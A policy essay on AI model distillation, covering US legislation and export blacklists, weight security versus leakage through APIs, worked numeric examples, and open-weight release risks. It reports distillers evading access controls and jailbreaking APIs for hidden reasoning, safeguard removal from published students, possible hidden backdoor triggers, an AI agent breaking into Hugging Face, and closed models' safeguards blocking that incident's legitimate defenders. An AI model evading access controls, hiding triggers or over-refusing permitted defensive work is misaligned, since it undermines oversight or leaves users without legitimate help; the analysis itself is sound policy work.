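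The bill would require an interagency committee to vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, such as advanced chips, to companies on that list. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks after the government finishes its first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 would not trigger a vote, though they could lead to frozen assets.

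The bill defines an attack broadly. Unauthorised extraction counts if the distiller gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the outputs. A French start-up that used its own name and paid for its access could therefore be put on the list for breaking those terms, while an American competitor that did the same would face a contract dispute at most.

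*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes objections to this reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. Requiring fraud would still cover the worst campaigns, since those relied on thousands of fake accounts.

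By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) had listed it in June among the measures its signatories wanted in the annual defence bill. The distillation bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The other House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October, is much milder. Its standards against distillation would be voluntary, according to Johnson, and it would set up a roundtable of government and industry on the defensive use of AI in cybersecurity.

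The government doesn't need a new law to put a company on the Entity List. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that by June an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October the administration had listed nobody over distillation. On 24 November it added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion of AI chips to China.

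Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt how much a listing would achieve. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic caught it distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. A listing restricts what a company can import but does not directly affect its accounts with resellers. The threat of a listing might still deter a company with more to lose. The US government eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers in January 2026, and Just Security points out that a listing would take that opportunity away. It also warns that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

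Tighter controls may affect Chinese developers anyway. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that the U.S. government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods these developers had long relied on.

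## Whether secrecy leaks however well weights are guarded

No provider has shown that it can sell a model's answers and also prevent others from training on them. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with people who conclude that there is little point in guarding the weights if someone can distil the model by sampling from it. One of his reasons is that DeepSeek's R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models, even if DeepSeek did distil o1.

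The objection works only if distillation gives a rival roughly what the weights would, soon enough to matter, and from every model worth stealing.

### What a distiller needs

Access to a released model is fairly cheap. Dwarkesh, in *What I learned this week*, guesses that a trillion tokens might capture most of what makes a leading model good. At the $25 per million tokens he quotes for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost $25 million, a small sum for a large AI company. That guess is more than twice the highest estimate of the tokens Moonshot and MiniMax had collected from Claude by February.

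Access may also be getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The effect on a student model depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, an economic analysis, assume that a student trained on n tokens reaches a quality of

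g(n) = q_max − k / nᵗ

Here q_max is the best quality the student could reach with unlimited tokens, which is assumed to be below the teacher's, and k and t describe how efficiently the student learns. With a tenth of the tokens, the student falls short of q_max by 10ᵗ times as much. If t is 0.1, the shortfall grows by 26%, but if t is 0.3, it doubles. So a distiller that loses 90% of its data can lose much less than 90% of the benefit, especially if it keeps its best questions.

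A distiller also needs a capable student model. These have become easier to find, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The computing power for further reinforcement learning is harder to get. The whole process also takes time, and it doesn't work on a model that the developer never offers to outsiders.

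### A worked example

Suppose a follower's best model scores 150 on some general scale of capability. A rival's released closed model scores 160, and the rival has an unreleased model that scores 166. If distillation recovers a share r of the gap to the released model, the follower reaches

150 + r × (160 − 150)

At 40%, that is 154. These numbers are invented, but the gaps are plausible. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models since January at 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

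| What the follower does | Follower's score | Distance from the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 16 |
| Distils, recovering 10% | 151 | 15 |
| Distils, recovering 40% | 154 | 12 |
| Distils, recovering 70% | 157 | 9 |
| Distils, recovering 100% | 160 | 6 |
| Steals the released model's weights | 160 | 6 |
| Steals the unreleased model's weights | 166 | 0 |

If distillation recovers 40%, the follower gains a quarter of what it would gain by stealing the unreleased model. Even full recovery would leave it 6 points behind that model. The follower might do better by adding its own training, but that extra gain would not come from the API.

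The shares measured on narrow tests can't be used as r in this formula, because a general scale combines many skills and transfer is so uneven. If maths made up a tenth of the scale, a student that recovered 90% of the gap in maths and 10% in everything else would recover only 18% overall, assuming the initial gaps were equal. Nobody has measured r for a commercial model on a general scale, so the 40% here is only an illustration.

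Delay makes distillation less valuable. Epoch AI's figures of 8 points and four months suggest that the leading models improve by roughly 2 points a month. If the follower would improve at the same rate without help, and needs three months to turn the collected answers into a finished model, it would have reached 156 by then anyway, only 4 points below the model that wrote the answers. The table shows the follower's gain over the score it would have reached on its own by the time the distilled model is finished.

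| Months until the follower can use the result | Gain from distilling at 40% | Gain from the stolen unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |

A thief with enough hardware could start using the stolen model almost at once, while a distiller has to train first. The fair comparison may therefore be 16 points for the thief against 1.6 for the distiller. This calculation slightly understates the gain from distillation, because a student that equals its teacher overall can still learn from it in subjects where the teacher is better.

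### What guarding the weights still protects

Weight security matters most for models that nobody outside the company can query. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can study a published proof, but it is a single example, and a distiller can't query the model for a million more.

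Some of an unreleased model's ability does get out indirectly. Interconnects notes that leading developers keep internal models to generate training data for the models they sell. A distiller who queries the public model may therefore be learning from a model trained on the internal model's outputs, but the distiller gets only the ability that survives both rounds of copying, and only after the public model is released.

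An unreleased model could also be worth more to a thief than its score suggests. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster, which would let a country that stole it do 15 months of research in three. Banerjee thinks theft would be much less attractive if the model didn't speed up research, because a thief would struggle to match the original developer's prices and could learn few of the training methods from the weights alone.

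For a released model, weight security protects only the capability that distillation fails to recover. In the example, theft would give the follower 10 points and distillation gives it 4, so guarding the weights protects the other 6. If distillation recovered 90% of the gain from theft, guarding the weights would protect only 1 point. The objection is therefore partly right about released models, because a thief gains less from the weights when more can be learned through the API. Banerjee makes a similar point about open-weight models, which reduce the value of stolen weights if the open models are only a couple of months behind.

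Lead time is another thing that weight security protects, and estimates of the current lead vary.

| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed or American models |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models on a general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
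| Chinese models on a general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The two benchmark figures come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests. The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Epoch AI calculated the figure for Chinese models. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, which suggests that scores on public ones make the followers look closer than they are. None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. They also leave out unreleased models, so the leading companies' real lead is longer.

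A lead of several months is modest by the standards of most technologies. It could become more valuable if leading companies use their best models to speed up their own research, which Epoch AI expects to matter much more within a few years. A more valuable lead might also make competition more dangerous. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that a company or country has less reason to race for a lead if rivals can steal the winning model. Better security would make the lead last longer, which would strengthen the incentive to race. The post presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't argue that weight security does more harm than good.

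Keeping the weights also lets the developer control how people modify its model. Weight security can prevent an unrestricted copy of the strongest model, but it can't prevent all unrestricted models, because a distiller can build a student without safeguards. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, which gives those customers some of the benefit of having the weights.

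Brundage argues that protecting the weights is realistic. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even inside the company. A data centre could therefore limit how much data leaves and investigate anything unusual.

### What it leaves exposed

Such a limit would not stop distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let the model's text out. At about four bytes per token, Dwarkesh's trillion tokens would come to roughly 4 terabytes, about as much data as the weights. That data would leave through the API in millions of ordinary replies.

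Securing a model's weights therefore doesn't stop others from copying skills the provider already sells access to. Coding agents are especially exposed because they edit files and run commands on the customer's own computer. Dwarkesh points out that a provider can hide the reasoning behind those actions but can't easily hide the actions. The provider could move all the work to computers it controls, but he thinks many developers would be reluctant to accept this.

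Dwarkesh also describes a way to learn these skills without seeing the hidden reasoning. A company that sells a coding product built on a closed model can see which version of the code each user finally accepted, often after ten or more exchanges. It can then train its own model with reinforcement learning, rewarding results like the accepted version. Its model might even surpass the closed model, because the users' corrections contain information that the closed model lacked.

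Training methods can leak too. A later RAND report finds that what it calls algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across an organisation and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It considers the problem manageable and says practical steps could greatly reduce the risk. Brundage is less hopeful about protecting most such secrets, which is partly why he would focus on the weights. A rival that learned the methods would still need the computing power to use them.

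### Distilling every new release

The worked example covers one round of distillation, but a follower can repeat the process with each new model, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude release suggests.

Suppose the leader releases a model every four months, each 8 points better than the last, and the follower gains only 5 points in that time by its own efforts. Without distillation, the gap widens by 3 points per release. If the follower also recovers a share r of the gap each time, a gap of G becomes

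(1 − r) × (G + 3)

after the next round. Starting from 10 points, the gap after a year would be 19 without distillation, about 15 if each round recovered 10%, and under 6 if each round recovered 40%. In the long run it would settle at 3(1 − r)/r, which is 27 points for 10% and 4.5 for 40%.

This is the best argument for the view that secrecy leaks. Distillation that closes less than half the gap each time never lets a slower developer catch up, but it can keep that developer permanently close. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made much the same claim in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. He wrote that distillation can't give China capabilities equal to America's but can bring it within a few months of them, and that it is a way to partly evade limits on chip exports.

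The calculation also helps test Interconnected's suggestion that letting some distillation continue might be a good way to keep a competitor behind. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* passes on the idea: Chinese companies that rely on copying may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, and cutting them off might force them to.

This would backfire on the leader in the example only if the follower's own progress rose from 5 points per release to more than 8. At 7 points, the gap would still widen. A rise above 8 is a lot to expect from a company that loses a useful source of data, particularly if a shortage of chips limits it. Companies such as DeepSeek also do a lot of original research while distilling, so copying doesn't seem to have stopped them from learning.

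### Selling access or keeping the lead

A developer could stop the leak by no longer selling API access, and Nathan Lambert takes leading developers' continued sales as evidence of how serious they think the leak is. He argued in February that if distillation were an extreme risk, they would offer their models only through their own products. He expected no leading company to give up its API soon, because customers expect one. Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that if Anthropic had a truly dangerous capability, the only coherent response would be to keep it out of any API that customers can query directly. He added that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as the company says, it should be able to secure that API.

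Lambert is right that selling a model while calling its outputs a grave danger is hard to defend. But a developer that keeps selling may value the revenue more than it fears the leak. Because much of the harm from a dangerous copy would fall on other people, a company could make that choice even if the leak were serious. A company that withdrew alone would also lose customers to rivals, whose models distillers could use instead.

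Developers have partly done what Lambert describes, as with the restricted release of Mythos, and sometimes under government pressure. In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

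Restricting access doesn't fully keep outsiders from using a model. Lambert notes that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos during its most limited private test. Selling only finished products wouldn't fully prevent distillation either, since a distiller can save the output of a chat app or coding tool. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's February disclosure didn't specify whether the distillers had used the API, the app or Claude Code.

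Leaving a model on sale also costs the developer money in the long term. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that developers can't tolerate distillation indefinitely because it will make earning enough revenue very hard, and he expects this to push them towards restricting access. At first, a distiller that pays for access adds some revenue. Dwarkesh's imagined distiller would bring in $25 million before the provider's running costs. The provider ends up worse off once the cheaper copy takes away more business than that.

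Raising the price does not reliably prevent distillation. In Sen and colleagues' main example, the competitor at first distils more as a cheap model becomes more expensive. Above a certain price it distils less, because it can win customers with a cheap model of lower quality. Large enough penalties stop distillation altogether if the provider can detect it, but users are then worse off because the provider has less competition and can charge more.

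For users' sake, Sen and colleagues would rather the provider distil its own model instead and sell a cheaper version that competes with the copy. This works only if the provider can launch it cheaply enough. The analysis also assumes that the competitor pays full price for its data, which a company using stolen payment details does not.

Holding back the best model avoids these problems, but it loses the developer sales and leaves everyone else with a weaker model. In the worked example, keeping the 166-point model private denies 6 points to honest customers as well as to the follower. *Model access for third parties* ranks non-release as the most severe way outsiders could fall behind the leading companies, followed by the delay between internal use and public release. Keeping a model internal also doesn't make it safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, because the company still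 has to control its own use of the model.

Some of the people Mills describes favour a compromise in which companies keep their most powerful models internal and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. A distiller would then see only those products' outputs. This would protect the models' other abilities but still expose the skills being sold, and narrow skills are often the easiest to copy.

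## What follows for open release

Publishing a model's weights gives away more in one step than a distiller could collect in months. If much of the model's ability will leak through its API anyway, publication may do less harm than it seems to. But most people can't use what leaks unless somebody trains a model on it and publishes the result, which may be a reason for more caution about publishing weights. People who hold these two views often have different models and misusers in mind.

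### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023) called it the critical question about open models. The paper proposed comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology, and found little evidence on how much risk open models add. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk, but concluded that research on misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was still insufficient to measure it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) says most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with what is already available.

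Distillation can reduce how much an open release adds to a follower's capability. In the earlier example, publishing the rival's 160-point model would add 10 points for a follower at 150, but only 6 for one that had already reached 154 through distillation.

How much harm publication adds, though, depends on the capability an attack requires. If an attack requires a model that scores 158, the distilled model is not capable enough, and all of the extra danger comes from publication. If the attack requires only 152, this follower could already carry it out with the distilled model.

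The case for open release can therefore depend on what it is compared with. When the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that defenders of open weights made much the same case a month later. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can monitor and ban its customers. Its availability is a good argument for selling a similar model with similar controls, but a much weaker one for releasing that model's weights.

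### The argument that distillation weakens the case against release

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues that distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of querying the API. He also writes that models that can attack existing computer systems are already widely available, so defenders need the best models too. He wants a US law against terms of service that forbid distillation, at least by American companies. American open-weight developers could then distill Claude or GPT directly instead of learning from Chinese models that may already have done so.

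Others reach a similar conclusion while relying less on distillation. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks freely available models have made it pointless to argue about withholding Anthropic's Mythos. In *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, Foundation Capital concedes that nobody can recall published weights, but expects open frontier models to exist whatever the United States does. The firm invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap models.

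If withholding weights protects little, it is harder to justify giving up the benefits of releasing them. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists lower prices, more competition and greater control for customers among those benefits. Its signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Lambert's Interconnects, and many of them would profit from these benefits. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia does well when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips.

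The benefit to defenders is easier to show. When an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with American closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. The team instead ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 log entries. A closed provider could also have solved this by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions, but Hugging Face needed a model immediately.

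### Does the dangerous ability leak?

The argument assumes that distillers obtain dangerous skills along with harmless ones. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI institutes suggest that the dangerous skills can take a while to acquire. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
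|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's code, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers about ordinary programming and other tasks, while Anthropic's filters blocked advanced hacking requests. The institutes switched off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that a distiller would have struggled to collect.

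That explanation is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills, and Chinese models had trailed American ones in this area before. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. But publishing one of the leading American models then would have given people hacking skills that no open model had.

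Such skills might spread through distillation anyway, only later, in which case the added risk of publishing a model's weights is some extra months of access. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. The institute describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

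A few months is long enough to fix many software flaws but may be far too short in biology. Dario Amodei argues in Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, a short delay would help biological defenders very little, and developers would have more reason to keep the capability out of every open model. Amodei wants models tested before release to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more.

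The expected leak also reduces the benefits of publication. If models distilled from a closed model will soon be available, researchers, companies and defenders can use them too, so publishing the original adds only what the distilled models lack, for good uses as well as bad ones. Some benefits still require the original's weights, such as research into how that particular model works. But counting the reduced risk alongside the full benefits makes publication look better than it is.

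Thompson's argument also depends on distillation being powerful. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded in July, hosts Lambert and Brand reject his claim that distillation becomes more valuable as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Lambert likes Thompson's proposal to legalise distillation for American companies, but fears that exaggerating what distillation can do will help people who want restrictions. Even if Lambert is right that distillation has little effect, capabilities may spread through Chinese companies' own research. That would still weaken the case against release, but distillation would have little to do with it.

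### The argument that distillation strengthens the case against release

Anthropic argued in February that the risk from distillation "multiplies" if the distillers publish their models. Just Security makes a similar argument for sanctions, warning that published student models without the original safeguards could reach both governments and private groups planning attacks. Both say open release makes distillation more dangerous, though neither concludes that governments should ban open weights.

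Open release also gives distillers capable models to train. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training on harmless answers from Claude made open-weight models better at dangerous tasks. The risk of releasing a model therefore includes what it could later learn from a stronger one.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it with further training. OpenAI tried a version of this before releasing gpt-oss, training the model for misuse in biology and hacking and then comparing it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's account of this work, acknowledges that collecting good training data requires experts and that the company could not give every comparison model the same training. A test before release also can't include training on answers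 from closed models that don't exist yet.

Distillers can already choose among many capable open models, so another of similar quality adds little to the danger of distillation unless it is unusually easy to train or run. A clearly better model gives every distiller a better starting point.

Open models can serve as teachers too. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that strong open teachers remove the need to use Claude or GPT, and may be easier to learn from. Publishing a leading model would end its owner's control over distillation, because distillers could query their own copies. For the same reason, they would have less incentive to create fake accounts.

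An open teacher doesn't guarantee a good student. Lambert and Brand point out that if distillation were enough, everyone could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs. Their argument is a useful check on exaggerated claims, but they made it early, when GLM-5.2 was only about a month old and Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights. Inkling matched its teacher, Kimi K2.5, in science, with the help of a great deal of reinforcement learning. An open teacher probably helps most when a company can already do the rest of the training.

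The argument is most convincing for students whose weights are published. A company that distils Claude and keeps the result private has spread the ability to itself and its customers. If it publishes the weights, someone else can remove whatever safeguards the student has and publish the altered version. Tse and colleagues describe how people who don't know how to train models can then download that version and run it.

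This is mainly an objection to releasing the student model, though. It gives Anthropic a reason to worry about what Moonshot publishes, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should release Claude. Releasing Claude would still make available whatever the student had failed to learn.

### How the answer depends on the actor

Tse and colleagues divide possible misusers into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The table combines the first two groups and covers the release of a closed model that is already on general sale and more capable than any open model.

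| Actor | What distillation already gives | What opening the model would add | After someone publishes a distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded lab | Part of the model's ability, more in targeted skills, after further training | The missing skills, full reasoning traces and a model ready to use | Little changes, because the lab could have trained a similar student, though it gains another teacher |
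| Smaller company | Some narrow skills, with a risk of losing its account | A strong general model to modify, if it can pay for the hardware | Much of this gain comes from the student, so opening the original adds only what the student lacks |
| Small group with little compute | Perhaps one narrow skill, using a small open-weight model | The full ability without the owner's controls, if someone else supplies the computing power | The student becomes available too, so opening the original adds only the skills that did not transfer |

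The first row comes closest to supporting the argument that distillation weakens the case against release, because a closed model's capabilities leak most through distillation to the organisations best able to use them. Open release would still save a well-funded lab time, because the lab could run the original model immediately.

Distillation by itself changes the case much less for a small group. In the numerical example, suppose the group uses an open model that scores 150. Another company's private distilled model at 154 doesn't help the group, so publishing the 160-point original would add the full 10 points. If the company publishes the distilled model, the group gains 4 points, and any later release of the original adds 6. The total is still 10, and the second release looks less dangerous only because the first has already happened.

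The remaining 6 points may matter more than the first 4. If the student model learned programming but not the most advanced hacking skills, releasing the original model would supply the skills that its safeguards had kept from the distiller.

Computing power is less of a barrier for small groups than the size of the largest models suggests. Lambert and Brand say that just loading Kimi K3 takes a server full of Nvidia's B300 chips, but a group can pay a hosting company per request to run an open model. The British institute estimated that one long attack simulation, using up to 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

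Hosted access leaves records, and the hosting company can refuse a customer. For very large open models, a few hosts may therefore have some of the control that the developer gave up, at least until someone distils a smaller version.

The difference between actors also explains some of Anthropic's position. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use a very powerful model for war or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, because a government could train its model in secret and give it only to its army. This fear concerns the first row, so he wants to restrict chip sales and industrial-scale distillation. His second fear, misuse in cyber and biological attacks, also involves groups in the third row, for whom publication matters a great deal.

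### Releasing a frontier model

Distillation is weakest as an argument for open release when outsiders can't query the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, so publishing its weights would give away nearly all of its lead. The argument is somewhat stronger for a model sold to the public, because well-funded rivals can already distill some of its capabilities.

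*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends keeping the most capable models closed while preserving open weights in lower tiers. Its main reason is that the developer loses control over downloaded copies. This reason still applies despite distillation, because the owner of a closed model can still control how people use the original.

Keeping strong models closed has its own risks. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. They could also divert money and attention from fixing vulnerable computer systems. Delaying the spread of strong models is much less valuable if defenders don't use the time to fix those systems.

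A developer can also choose an option between secrecy and immediate publication. In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for an open model that would exceed the best closed ones. They describe how Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then to API customers, before publishing the weights. Some Zhipu employees helped write the framework, so the company has an interest in presenting this as good practice. Testing in stages can reveal a dangerous skill, but publishing the weights afterwards still makes that skill available to everyone.

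Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* proposes selling permission to distil. A verified company could pay to train on a closed model's outputs for certain skills, perhaps some time after the model's release, while the most sensitive biology and hacking skills stayed off limits. Smaller companies could then distil the model lawfully without its weights being released to everyone. But Sequoia would let buyers publish the models they train, so the skills could still reach everyone. The provider would at least know who had trained on its outputs and could negotiate conditions in advance.

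Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Foundation Capital thinks Anthropic's proposals come close to banning open weights. Testing would ban only the models that failed, but open models would probably fail more often, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law that exempts open models cannot deal with catastrophic risks, because it would let anyone publish any model as long as the weights are open.

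### Releasing a model that open models already match

The gpt-oss release in August 2025 is a clearer case for publication. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's larger open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. OpenAI therefore judged the marginal risk small. That conclusion doesn't depend on distillation, because anyone could already download comparable models.

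The result was more reassuring about the release than about the general level of danger. The best models on that test, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people now download the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month. If someone discovers a serious danger later, OpenAI can't withdraw those copies.

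Small marginal risks can also add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns about this, and OpenAI's account of gpt-oss describes how successive releases could gradually raise the danger to a high level without any obvious jump. If each of eight releases increases the risk by 10% over the one before, the total more than doubles:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

Published student models make this problem worse by dividing large steps into smaller ones. Suppose a regulator rejects any release that scores more than 6 points above the best open model. If the best open model scored 150, the regulator would reject the 160-point model. But if someone published the 154-point student first, the regulator would approve the student, which adds 4 points, and then the 160-point model, which adds 6, so the 160-point model would still be released.

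One remedy is to compare every new model with those available on a fixed date. Another is to set an absolute limit on dangerous capabilities alongside the marginal test, as OpenAI recommends considering. Either could stop a developer from using a competitor's unsafe release to justify its own. But a cautious developer might then have to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

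None of this is a good reason to restrict open models in general. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends treating advanced models separately, because the most downloaded open models range from small to very large and don't carry the same risks. A small model for reading scanned documents, for example, doesn't need the same scrutiny as Kimi K3.

### Restricting distilled models that are already public

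A government can also try to stop people from using an open model because its developer trained it by distillation. In July, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. Sanctioning the developer is a different policy from restricting the model's users, though both respond to distillation.

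In May, Nathan Lambert warned in *The distillation panic* that the phrase "distillation attack" will make people associate an ordinary research method with crime. He accepts that some Chinese companies break into or trick APIs to obtain reasoning that providers meant to hide, and he wants them stopped, but he would call this conduct jailbreaking or abuse.

Lambert's concern matters in practice because so many models have some distillation in their history. He writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models he worked on learned from both open and closed ones. In a less direct case, a team might use GPT to create training examples for a small document-reading model, use that model to clean a large text collection, and then train a third model on the cleaned text. It is unclear whether the third model counts as a distilled copy of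 GPT. Anyone enforcing a rule against models "derived from distillation" would have to answer that question for thousands of models with poorly documented histories.

Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he worries that vague legal risks or burdensome requirements could have the same effect on people without large legal departments. Western academics and small companies would lose most, because they depend heavily on Chinese open models and have no immediate replacement. He estimates that building widely used alternatives would take more than six months, and that many researchers would move to closed services or other subjects before then. The Chinese companies would probably continue distilling.

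Amodei agrees that banning American businesses from using open models would not address his security concerns, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban could weaken defenders if attackers elsewhere kept using the same models. Lambert and Brand consider this one of the best arguments against restrictions, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. The argument is weaker as a defence of new releases, because a domestic ban on a public model mostly affects people who obey the law, whereas withholding a model keeps it from attackers too.

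After a series of serious software vulnerabilities became public in October, Lambert revisited the security question in a post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* If open models became more dangerous, the case for testing new ones before release would be stronger, but a domestic ban still wouldn't remove copies that attackers already have.

More targeted measures would not restrict the models' users. Sokhansanj wants the government to focus on fraudulent access and to study whether existing open models provide the same dangerous help as distilled ones. The open letter supports legal action against unlawful extraction but not against distillation as a technique. Just Security goes further and proposes sanctions, but predicts that the first step, the Entity List, would cause American businesses little immediate disruption.

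Some limits on use may still make sense for reasons unrelated to distillation. Sequoia Capital notes that a developer could hide a harmful behaviour in a model that appears only after a particular trigger, and that a buyer can't rule this out even with the weights. It doesn't accuse any Chinese company of doing this. But for defence systems or critical infrastructure, the possibility may be reason enough to avoid a model.
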